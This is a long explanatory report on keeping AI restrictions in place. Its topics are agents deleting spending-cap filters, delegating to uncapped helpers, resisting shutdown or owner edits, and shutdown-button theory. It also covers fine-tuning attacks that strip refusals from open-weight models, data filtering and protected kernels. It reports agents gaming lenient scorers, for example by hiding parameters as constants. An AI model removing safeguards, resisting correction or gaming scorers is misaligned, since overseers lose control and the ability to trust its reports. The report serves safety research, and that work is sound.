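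Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all systems that can rewrite themselves would protect their utility functions from modification. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep an office stocked with paper. If it swapped this goal for another, it would later buy less paper. The agent judges that outcome by its current goal, so it rates the swap badly. Omohundro called this a drive, meaning a tendency that appears unless designers explicitly counteract it. He also discussed exceptional systems that would want to change their goals.

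Another drive he describes is self-improvement, which puts most restrictions at risk. A filter in the agent's code is not part of its goals, so deleting it is an improvement unless obeying it helps the agent achieve those goals.

### What the cap is worth to the agent

Suppose the agent that orders office supplies under a $100 cap gets a payoff of 10 for completing its task under the cap and 15 for completing it over the cap, perhaps because large orders get a discount. Editing its own code reduces its payoff by 1. If the cap is only a filter in the code, the agent gets 10 by leaving the filter alone and 15 − 1 = 14 by removing it, so it removes the filter.

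Suppose the developer also writes the cap into the agent's goals, with a penalty of 100 for exceeding it. Removing the filter and placing a large order then gives 15 − 1 − 100 = −86, so the agent keeps the cap. Any penalty above 4 would have been enough.

But if the penalty counts only the agent's own purchases, the agent can gain by delegating. Suppose it can set up a second agent, with no cap, at a cost of 1. The second agent places the large order, and the first agent gets 14.

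| What the agent's goals count | Obey the cap | Remove the filter and exceed the cap | Have a second agent exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| The task, minus 100 if its own order exceeds the cap | 10 | −86 | 14 |
| The task, minus 100 if its own order or that of any agent it sets up exceeds the cap | 10 | −86 | −86 |

The last row closes this gap, but there may be others, such as splitting one order into two. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, argue that added penalties generally have this weakness. A penalty for deception, for example, gives the agent a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They think it is a mistake to build a system that runs such a search at all, even if the search is likely to fail. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns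 bread.

A penalty can also be too broad. If the agent loses 100 points whenever anyone in the firm spends over $100, it gains by blocking a manager's legitimate $500 order.

The developer could instead leave the cap in the filter and increase the penalty for editing. For a single order, any penalty above 5 would deter the agent. But the agent incurs the penalty once and benefits on every later order. Over 1,000 orders, removing the cap is worth 5,000, so even a penalty of 500 would not deter it.

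### Present goals or future goals

An agent with the penalty in its goals might also delete it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that whether it would do so depends on which goals it uses to judge the future. In their model, the agent chooses at every step both what to do and which program or goals to use next. They deliberately overestimate its powers by letting it make any modification at any time.

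Some agents judge each future moment by the goals they will have at that moment. Such an agent would delete the penalty, since afterwards nothing would count against a large order. It would score even higher by adopting a utility function that gives every outcome the highest possible score. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its utility permanently to 1. From then on, how the program plays doesn't matter, as long as nobody changes the setting back. They also prove that an agent of this kind can't score higher with any other policy.

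Other agents judge outcomes by their present goals but don't foresee that an edit will change how they act later. They are indifferent to editing themselves, so they may do it by accident and then perform badly.

An agent that does foresee the effects, and judges them by its present goals, keeps the penalty. Deleting it would lead the agent's later self to place the large order, which scores −86 by the agent's present goals. Everitt and colleagues proved that every later version of such an agent will still act optimally by the original goals. The agent can make harmless changes, such as replacing its program with a faster one that behaves the same way, so the developer doesn't need to penalize self-modification itself.

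The proof makes Omohundro's claim more precise, but it covers only the agent's goals. For example, developers often make a learning agent occasionally take random actions so that it doesn't keep a mistaken view of the world. These actions typically lower its expected utility, so an agent that judges changes to itself by its present goals may edit itself to stop taking them.

The proof also doesn't cover tampering with the information that the goals depend on. Everitt and colleagues note that the chess agent could keep its goal and still tamper with the chessboard program to get a high reward without winning. A purchasing agent that loses 100 for every order recorded above $100 could likewise falsify the records.

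An agent that protects its goals from its own edits also has a reason to protect them from its owner's. Suppose a manager wants to remove the cap and asks a programmer to delete the penalty. By the agent's current goals, this would lead to an outcome worth 15 − 100 = −85 instead of 10, so the agent would give up as much as 95 to prevent it. Everitt and colleagues list resistance to modification as the main risk with this kind of agent. The risk is serious because developers may get the goals wrong at first.

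The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues for an agent that considers both its present and its future goals, which could let people change those goals. A simple version would take a weighted average of the two. With the numbers above, if present goals have a weight of *w*, the agent accepts the owner's change when 15 − 100*w* is more than 10, which means *w* is below 5%. But it deletes the penalty without being asked when 14 − 100*w* is more than 10, which means *w* is below 4%. The agent therefore accepts the owner's change without making the same change itself only when *w* is between 4% and 5%. The weights don't distinguish the owner's change from the agent's own, apart from the small amount the agent loses by editing itself, so a developer would need some other way to give the owner priority.

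### Proof before every edit

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent already knows what each edit will do. By their description, the Gödel machine, designed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, may rewrite any part of its code, but it must first prove that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that removed its own log, is named after this design but uses tests instead of proofs.

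Requiring a proof would prevent a machine from deleting a safeguard because of a lucky test result, which caused many of the losses in So and colleagues' experiments. But it wouldn't protect a cap that is outside the utility function. If the machine had accurate information about the filter and the prices, it could prove that 14 is more than 10 and delete the filter.

Another problem arises when the rewrite produces a new agent that does its own reasoning. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, with similar goals, so that the design repeats like a tile pattern across a floor. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle for the simplest version of such an agent.

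Suppose the purchasing agent places an order only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms *T*, that the order is safe. It wants to build a smarter successor that uses *T* in the same way. It can't check all of the successor's future orders in advance, because if it could work them all out itself, it would have little reason to build the successor. It therefore needs a general argument:

1. The successor places an order only if it has proved from *T* that the order is safe.
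2. If *T* proves that an order is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore, every order the successor places is safe.

The agent can't prove the second step, even though it seems obvious. Löb's theorem states that if *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true", then *T* proves *S*. So unless *T* already proves *S*, the agent can't use *T* to show that a proof of *S* in *T* would guarantee that *S* is true. If *T* could prove this guarantee for every statement, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

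The agent can still trust a successor with weaker axioms. Let *T*₁ consist of some basic axioms *T*₀ plus the assumption that everything *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ add the same assumption about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₁₀ can trust a successor that uses *T*₉, which can trust one that uses *T*₈. After ten generations, the successor has only *T*₀ and can't approve another successor this way. An agent that requires proof therefore has to stop building successors that reason as well as it does or stop requiring proof. If it stops requiring proof, nothing guarantees that the cap will survive.

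The mathematician Stuart Armstrong noticed that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic results for such agents. In one, an agent chooses in advance a plan covering every situation it might face. If outcomes depend only on its behavior, the agent never strictly prefers a plan in which it modifies itself. That condition rules out, for example, a world where agents are punished for being written in C++ instead of Python. The proof is that for any plan that includes self-modification, another plan produces the same behavior without it.

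Demski and colleagues don't find this result very satisfying, because the agent settles everything in a single calculation and never has to trust a later decision. Another of their results covers an agent that decides case by case, but it depends on what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good. Both results are about how the agent makes choices, and neither shows that it would keep a separate filter that stops it from carrying out those choices.

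### Passing on the shutdown button

Even an agent that could verify its successors would need a reason to give them the restriction. Soares and colleagues studied this problem using a button that shuts an agent down. They wanted the agent to pursue its normal goal unless someone pressed the button, and then to shut down. It should not prevent anyone from pressing the button or cause them to press it, and any agents it built should obey the button too.

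The obvious approach is to give the agent some utility for shutting down when someone presses its shutdown button. If that utility is too low, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If it is too high, the agent gains by getting someone to press the button, possibly by doing harm until the programmers react.

Soares and colleagues therefore examined a version of Armstrong's "utility indifference", which adds compensation when someone presses the button:

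compensation = expected normal utility if nobody presses the button − expected shutdown utility if someone does.

With this compensation, the agent expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up anything to influence the outcome. But it also won't give up anything to make sure the button works on the agents it builds.

Suppose the purchasing agent builds a second agent to handle deliveries. Making the second agent obey the shutdown button lowers the normal utility from 10 to 9.99. Once someone presses the button, the shutdown utility is 0 if the second agent stops and −1,000 if it carries on.

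| | Nobody presses the button | Someone presses it, before compensation | Compensation | Someone presses it, after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second agent obeys the button | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Second agent ignores the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The purchasing agent expects a utility of 10 if it leaves the mechanism out and 9.99 if it includes it, so it leaves it out. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent makes this choice however small the saving and however low the shutdown utility. The agent has no reason to avoid the damage, because the compensation makes up for it.

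The method also gives the agent an incentive to press its own button. Suppose its normal utility is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected normal utility in the formula rises to 10, and the agent gets 10 in compensation after tails.

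Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the coin problem, but that the failure to pass on the button would be harder to fix because it comes from the compensation itself. It also isn't clear what a good solution would look like. An agent that put preserving the button above everything else might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

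In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), Nayebi claims to have found the first complete formal solution to the problem of making an agent corrigible, meaning that it accepts human correction. The agent has five separate scores, for deferring to humans, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The scores are weighted so that no gain on the task can outweigh a safety score. In the basic version, the agent always waits for human approval before it acts, so a firm using it would have to do a lot of supervision.

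Nayebi's agents pass on their restrictions because the model defines creating an agent so that the new one inherits all five scores. Soares and colleagues asked how to give the agent a reason to pass the restrictions on, which is a different question from the one Nayebi answers. A developer would have to build a system in which the agent couldn't create successors any other way. Nayebi acknowledges that the framework isn't a ready-made solution for current language models.

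### Who approves changes to the approver?

A system that makes new agents inherit restrictions must also be protected from the agents' edits. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, discuss an approver that accepts a self-edit only if the agent performs at least as well as before and people can still correct it. They argue that the approver is just "another object of optimization" if the agent can loosen, bypass or delete it.

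An approver that the agent can edit adds little protection, as the purchasing agent shows. Suppose the approver rejects any change to the cap, but the agent can rewrite the approver at a cost of 1. Rewriting the approver and then removing the cap gives the agent 15 − 2 = 13, which is still more than the 10 it gets with the cap. The approver reduces the agent's gain from removing the cap only from 4 to 3. If the agent can't change or bypass the approver, the best it can do is 10.

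Wang and colleagues suggest several ways to protect the approver, including hardware, a monitor that nobody can change while the agent is running, and a separate approval system. Another way is to have the approver judge changes to itself by its own standard. This works only if every change has to go through the approver, as with Anderson's reference monitor. An agent can't rewrite a human approver, but it may be able to mislead one. Demski and colleagues count both manipulating humans and direct self-modification as ways to remove safeguards.

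Protecting the approver from the agent's edits also has a drawback, because the approver then doesn't improve along with the agent and the owner has to update it. If its tests don't detect a problem, such as the loss of one of several overlapping safeguards, the problem remains until a person finds it.

Wang and colleagues also argue that an agent can become impossible to correct without hostile intent. For example, an agent might learn both from success at its task and from human corrections. If it edits itself to give the corrections less and less weight, it can keep getting better at its task while people lose the ability to change how it does that task.

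Wang and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence for this. They trained a small classifier on artificial data, either up to a fixed limit or well past it, and then gave both versions the same corrective training. Accuracy before the correction was almost identical, at 91.7% and 91.5%, but the version that had trained for longer improved about 12% less from the correction. This difference is much smaller than the spread they report for either figure. The classifier also didn't edit itself. The case for protecting the approver follows from what the agent can change, so it doesn't depend on this experiment.

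### Language models are not maximizers

Nearly all of these results assume that the agent maximizes a fixed utility function, and current language models don't clearly have one. Training gives them tendencies, but a new prompt can change what they pursue. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an online explanation of the 2015 paper, stresses that the paper's results follow directly from maximizing expected utility. They may not apply to a model that doesn't do this.

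The measurements of self-editing support this objection. In Hossain and Mahmud's first trials, OpenAI's model left its limits alone when requests didn't give it permission to change settings. A maximizer choosing between 14 and 10 would have changed them without permission. Everitt and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that increasingly intelligent systems may converge on perfect rationality. That may be true, but it is a prediction about future systems.

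The Löbian obstacle doesn't affect today's agents, because they don't need a proof before they act. The failure of utility indifference doesn't affect them either, because it depends on an exact compensation that nobody gives a language model.

The argument for protecting the approver applies whether or not the agent is a maximizer. An agent could edit its approver because a stranger told it to, or because it mistook the code for clutter, and either edit would still remove the restriction. Delegation also remains a problem, because a rule about "orders placed by this agent" doesn't cover orders placed by a helper that the agent starts, whatever its reason for starting it.

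One of Nayebi's results also still holds, because it applies to computer programs in general. No procedure can determine, for every possible altered agent, whether it will ever break its safety rules. Such a procedure could also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops running, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. A developer can still verify a particular simple program, such as the page of code that compares a payment with 100. Nayebi shows that checking an agent's behavior over a limited number of steps is also feasible.

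A system can act like a maximizer even if its language model doesn't. A gate that keeps whichever version scores better is in effect comparing 14 with 10. For example, So and colleagues' harnesses lost a rule that had made the agent fail some of its tasks. Adding a test for harm to the gate is like adding the penalty of 100 to the agent's goals, and it has the same weakness, because edits that cause harm the test doesn't cover can still raise the score.

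## Can a restriction be trained into a model so that later training does not remove it?

An approver can protect a restriction only while the model runs on a computer that the developer or owner controls. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the approver, the harness or the filters. The only restrictions left are the ones in the weights, and anyone with the weights can train the model further.

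Developers have tried two ways to make such restrictions last. One is to train the model to refuse certain requests and make the refusals hard to remove. The other is to keep the relevant knowledge out of the model.

### Refusing and not knowing

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, which usually takes most of the computing power, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text and picks up facts and skills along the way. Developers then fine-tune it on far fewer examples to make it a useful assistant, and this is usually when it learns to refuse. For example, a chatbot that declines to explain how to pick a lock learned about locks in pretraining, before it learned to decline.

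Training a model to decline requests changes little of what it knows. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that pretraining gives a model capabilities almost indiscriminately, and that later training mostly brings them out in a usable form. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote earlier research that described the effect of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around capabilities that hardly change. So a burglar with the weights only needs to undo the model's habit of declining, which takes much less training than teaching it about locks.

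Some researchers have tried to remove the knowledge itself after pretraining, by disrupting the way the model represents a subject internally. They call this unlearning. According to Rathi and Radford, current methods fail after just a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training by someone who wants to defeat a safeguard. (In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples and the training program adjusts the weights once.)

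A developer can instead delete the documents about locks before pretraining starts. Strictly speaking, the model then lacks a capability rather than having a restriction. The burglar must teach it about locks himself, which requires suitable documents as well as a computer.

### A release that nobody can take back

Lasting restrictions matter more for open-weight models, because their releases are harder to undo. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but existing copies would still work. It could also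 publish a safer version, but people who preferred the old behavior wouldn't install it.

People who alter a model can also share the altered version. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) said that the model-sharing site Hugging Face had about 7,000 models that people had fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards.

By September 2026 Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, was selling a version of GLM-5.3 from which it had removed the mechanisms that made the model refuse requests. The Chinese developer Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 with open weights in August. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that Abliteration advertised its version for offensive cybersecurity work that other models refuse to do. The company says the model's other abilities are unchanged, but it has an obvious interest in saying so. Abliteration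 kept two restrictions, on text describing child sexual abuse material and on text describing self-harm, and Z.ai had no say in that choice.

Wright thinks the company was aiming at developers annoyed by refusals of harmless requests, the kind of refusals that customers of Anthropic's Fable 5 had complained about. If so, overly broad restrictions help create a market for removing them.

### Twenty-one models, nine kinds of tampering

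*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well refusals survive tampering in 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Of the nine kinds of tampering it used, six fine-tune the model on harmful data, two fine-tune it on harmless data, and one interferes with its internal signals while it runs. A defense may hold against one choice of settings and fail against another, so the study ran 40 trials for each pairing of a model with a kind of tampering.

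After each trial, an AI grader used the StrongREJECT scale to score the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. The score depends on whether the model complied and on how specific and convincing its answer was, so an average of 0.74 doesn't mean the model complied with 74% of the requests. The grader doesn't check whether the instructions in an answer would work, so a confident wrong answer can score highly.

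The researchers considered only trials in which the model lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because tampering can produce a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to be much help. In one case, tampering cut the MMLU-Pro score of the model Qwen3-8B from 59% to 18%.

Even with the limit, every model had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no added defenses, the worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. These figures are slightly high because each is the maximum of up to 360 noisy trials, and such a maximum tends to be partly luck. Some models also refused little to begin with. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, scored 0.64 before tampering and 0.90 after.

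Larger models did no better in preliminary tests with 30 trials each. After one kind of harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the smaller Llama model. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was the largest model in the study, but it is smaller than gpt-oss-120b.

### Defenses that others tested

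Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defenses against tampering. One of these defenses, TAR (2024), trains the model against simulated attacks so that its safeguards will survive real ones. TAR's developers reported that it withstood hundreds or thousands of steps of fine-tuning.

In TamperBench, TAR lowered Llama's worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any tampering, the TAR version scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and a more lenient grader raised the score to 24%. Much of TAR's effect may therefore come from making the model less capable overall. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparisons because it was expensive and delicate to run and had done badly in earlier outside tests.

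Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Two did better against a much weaker attack, a short training run in which only 2% of the data was harmful. One of them lowered Qwen3-8B's score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defense could help a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on the company's own servers, where it can screen the data and limit the training. It doesn't help once the weights are public, because attackers can then train on as much harmful data as they like.

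In a review of the field, Casper and colleagues found that developers of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of adversarial fine-tuning, but when other researchers try to break the defenses, the best ones last only several hundred steps. The gap is smaller than it looks, because one step usually covers several examples. With 16 examples per step, 300 steps would use 4,800 examples. Hossain and colleagues, citing an earlier version of that review, give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look much wider.

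Outside testers have repeatedly broken defenses that their inventors thought were strong. Attackers can use methods that the inventors did not test. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defense can only increase the effort required.

### Losing refusals through harmless training

Organizations routinely fine-tune models on their own documents, which can unintentionally weaken refusals. In TamperBench, the two kinds of harmless fine-tuning raised the models' harmfulness scores while barely reducing their abilities. The average harmfulness score across the two kinds was 0.35 for the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.26 for a version with a defense called CRL. For each kind, the researchers picked the most harmful of the 40 trials that stayed within the limit on ability loss, so a typical company would probably see less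 damage.

Unlearning can fail in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. The method quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the forbidden subject.

An insurer that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its claims letters could therefore end up with a model that refuses less, and nobody could tell this from reading the letters. The insurer would have to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning, because the developer's results apply only to the original model.

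### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model that had never learned a subject would be harder to tamper with. They pretrained several models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Some models got all the text, while for the others a filter first removed documents about biology that could be useful for weapons.

The simplest filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list. It removed more than 8% of the documents, many of them harmless. A more careful version, used in the last part of training, used a small language model to select which of the flagged documents to remove. This took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

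To measure what the models knew, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about relatively harmless biology that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A model could do well on the original test without knowing any biology, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rated each answer separately and couldn't compare them.

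They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the models with circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia left their scores on that subject unchanged. This makes sense, because unrelated articles can disrupt trained refusals but can't supply missing facts about viruses.

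The filtered models were less resistant to an attack that interfered with their internal signals. The attack was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, but not when the models rated each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Combining the filter with circuit breaking gave better protection against this attack.

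The researchers also trained models on false information about biology, on the theory that this would make the correct knowledge even harder to restore than filtering alone. They found no convincing benefit over filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The documents may have taught the models enough about biology to guess better.

### Supplying the missing information

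A model that lacks a fact can still use it if somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well on them when given the relevant summary with each question. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defense the researchers tried, alone or combined with filtering, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summary.

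How much this weakens filtering depends on how hard the information is to find. If a model can find it with a web search, a person usually can too, so the model adds less. But experts are better than beginners at searching for answers in their field and understanding what they find. The same may be true of models, in which case a model that lacks the knowledge but has a search tool would be less dangerous than one that has the knowledge. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

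The weakness could be useful to a developer that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a developer could give the model access to a database of sensitive documents when it serves trusted users, and withhold the database from everyone else. The same model could then help a vaccine researcher but lack the knowledge to help other customers with the subject.

Filtering also works much better for knowledge than for behavior. Models trained on text without insults and other toxic material do not reliably resist attempts to make them toxic, and are sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues think this is because scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of the documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. The $100 spending cap is a rule about behavior too. An agent that orders office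 supplies has to know about prices and orders, so filtering could not remove its ability to overspend without removing its ability to buy paper.

Even for knowledge, the results of filtering vary. Casper and colleagues cite a test of gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective, and other work in which it failed for narrow scientific topics. They also question how well it would separate closely connected skills, such as attacking and defending computers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still describes filtering as one of the most durable defenses available, but recommends using it with others.

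### What the attack costs

Each of the 10,000-step fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two graphics chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a very large amount of training, and that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run a few thousand more.

O'Brien and colleagues think the data would be a greater obstacle. The WMDP paper reports a cost of over $200,000 for its datasets and tests, which cover other subjects besides biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore estimate that collecting good training material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable help from experts. Dangerous material would probably be harder to get than the fairly harmless papers in their experiment.

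This is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether finding the data would be a serious obstacle. It would be a small obstacle for a group that already had the documents and only wanted a model to explain them. It would also shrink if somebody published a suitable dataset, since any later attacker could use it.

### Does filtering work better in larger models?

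Later experiments have mostly used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford removed individual words and phrases about medicine instead of whole documents, which let them keep more of the related biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering affected the larger ones more. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was less effective, with the filtered model matching an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing power.

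These ratios describe the models before anyone attacks them. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models were ten times as robust to adversarial fine-tuning as a model treated with a leading unlearning method. They also tested whether a model must know about a subject to recognize which requests to refuse. The filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did.

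In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with a second method. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical articles an attacker needed to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one.

| Defense | Tokens needed, 113 million parameters | Tokens needed, 1.03 billion parameters |
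|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Removing words and phrases | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Removing documents, then unlearning | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Removing documents, with suppression during pretraining | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

With suppression during pretraining, the attack on the larger model took about 20 times as long as with filtering alone. The comparison between sizes isn't exact, because Glarou and Jaggi used gentler suppression and removed more words and phrases for the largest models. Suppression also made the models somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

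Undoing the strongest defense still took only about 0.01% as many tokens as pretraining the larger model, which used around 20 billion (about 20 per parameter).

The figures for filtering alone look much worse than those in *Deep Ignorance*, where models resisted about 300 million tokens of further training, but the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how soon a model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model. A model can probably get better at this by picking up the articles' style without learning much medicine. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could answer questions.

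Some developers already depend on filtering. The training data for Evo 2, an open model that works with genetic sequences, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The training data for ESM3-open, an open model that works with proteins, excludes many viral proteins. The developers filtered this data before anyone had tested how well filtering resists tampering in biological models, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

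### A challenge to the *Deep Ignorance* result

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute the idea that an ignorant model must be slow to learn. How much a model knows and how fast it learns are separate properties, as a model with a single weight *θ* can show. Suppose the right answer *Y* is either 1 or −1, and the model starts with *θ* = 0, which gives no information about *Y*. Training reduces the error ½(*θ* − *Y*)², whose slope is *θ* − *Y*. With a step size of 1, the first step gives

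*θ* = 0 − (0 − *Y*) = *Y*.

The model goes from having no information about the answer to producing the right answer in one step. Real models have billions of weights and learn much more slowly, but the example rules out a general guarantee based only on the information a model lacks.

Rosati and colleagues then rewrote the weights of the *Deep Ignorance* models in a mathematically equivalent form, which left each model's answers the same but changed how quickly it learned. In a short fine-tuning test, the rewritten filtered model learned the material about as well as the original unfiltered one. Rewriting the unfiltered model instead could make it learn more slowly than the filtered one. The rewriting took little computing power and no extra data, so an attacker could easily do it before fine-tuning.

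They conclude that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues found was an artifact of how the weights were written. Their experiment is too limited to support such a strong claim. It covered 293 steps, compared with up to 10,000 in the original study, and they repeated each attack only three times. The rewritten filtered model still scored somewhat lower than the original unfiltered one on questions outside its training material, though three runs are too few to tell whether that difference is real.

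The attacks also differed. Rosati and colleagues measured how quickly the models learned answers to test questions, while O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on scientific papers and then tested what they had learned. A filtered model might learn a set of answers quickly but still need many papers to understand the subject. Repeating the longer attack on the rewritten models would show how much of the original advantage remains.

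## How can the code that enforces a restriction be protected from change?

Training can't reliably make a restriction last. But an organization that runs the model on its own computers can put the restriction in ordinary code outside the model, such as the payment program that enforces the $100 cap. Engineers have developed several ways to protect code from changes, mostly for software updates and phones, but none prevents every kind of change.

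### Out of the agent's reach

The simplest protection is to keep the code where the agent can't write to it. Hossain and Mahmud's check covers only one tool, but an operating system that denies the agent write access to the file also stops changes made through a command line.

*Infinity Machine* (Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, 2026) describes an AI research agent that follows this principle. The agent searches for better solutions to problems in mathematics, chip design and other fields, and it can propose changes to itself. The parts it may change, called the genome, include its prompts, tools and notes on what has worked. A protected core, called the kernel, holds the programs that score the agent's work, the hidden test data, the budget and the history of earlier versions. Anything that would let the agent change its own score belongs in the kernel.

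The agent works in a sandbox that contains none of the kernel's files. When it proposes an edit to itself, the kernel checks that the edit changes at most 12 files, all in the genome, and that every kernel file is byte-for-byte unchanged. An edit that touches the kernel fails before any scoring. Other edits go to an acceptance gate, which rejects the new version if its scores drop by more than 0.03 on either of two sets of tasks, or if it costs more than 1.5 times as much to run. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel holds the edit for a person to review.

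The experiments barely tested this protection. Only one edit that the system had written for itself reached the gate, and it failed because it doubled the cost for a tiny gain. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan saw no attempt to read the hidden data or escape from the sandbox, but did not search the records systematically. The gate measures only performance and cost, so a spending rule would have no special protection in the agent's prompts and would have to be in the kernel.

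The bigger weakness was in the scoring programs, several of which were wrong. Agents exploited lenient scorers four times, usually within one round. In one task, they had to find the smallest neural network that could add ten-digit numbers. After two and a half minutes, an agent claimed to have done it with one parameter. It had turned four other parameters into constants in the program, which the scorer didn't count, so the true number was five. In a search for planets in telescope data, another agent noticed that the scorer gave extra credit for dips in a star's light that occurred only once or twice, and submitted 279 of them.

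The system can also write its own tasks and scorers. The kernel tests each new scorer on cases with known answers, and a second agent tries to fool the scorer. One scorer passed both checks even though it ranked solutions backwards. The task was to sort 31 numbers with a fixed sequence of fewer comparisons than the existing record of 180. The scorer gave the record 0.455 and would have given a sequence of 179 comparisons only 0.364. No agent found a shorter sequence, so the mistake did no damage.

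The scorer for the planet search needed four rewrites, so somebody had to be able to change the protected code.

### Signing releases

A digital signature limits who can make such changes. The developer keeps a private key secret, and every computer that runs the program has the matching public key. To sign a release, the developer calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and uses the private key to turn it into a signature. A computer that receives the file recalculates the hash and uses the public key to check it against the signature. If anyone has altered a single character of the file, the check fails.

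Signing therefore stops an intruder, a hosting company or an agent from passing off an altered payment program as the real one. It doesn't stop anyone who has the private key or catch the developer's own mistakes. Nvidia's cards accepted the driver that lacked the mining limiter because Nvidia had signed it.

Requiring several signatures makes a stolen key less useful. Suppose that each key has a 5% chance of falling into the wrong hands in a given year, independently of the others. If one signature is enough and there is one key, the risk is 5%. If a release needs two signatures out of three, a thief must get at least two keys. With *q* as the risk for each key, the chance of that is

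3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³ = 0.7%.

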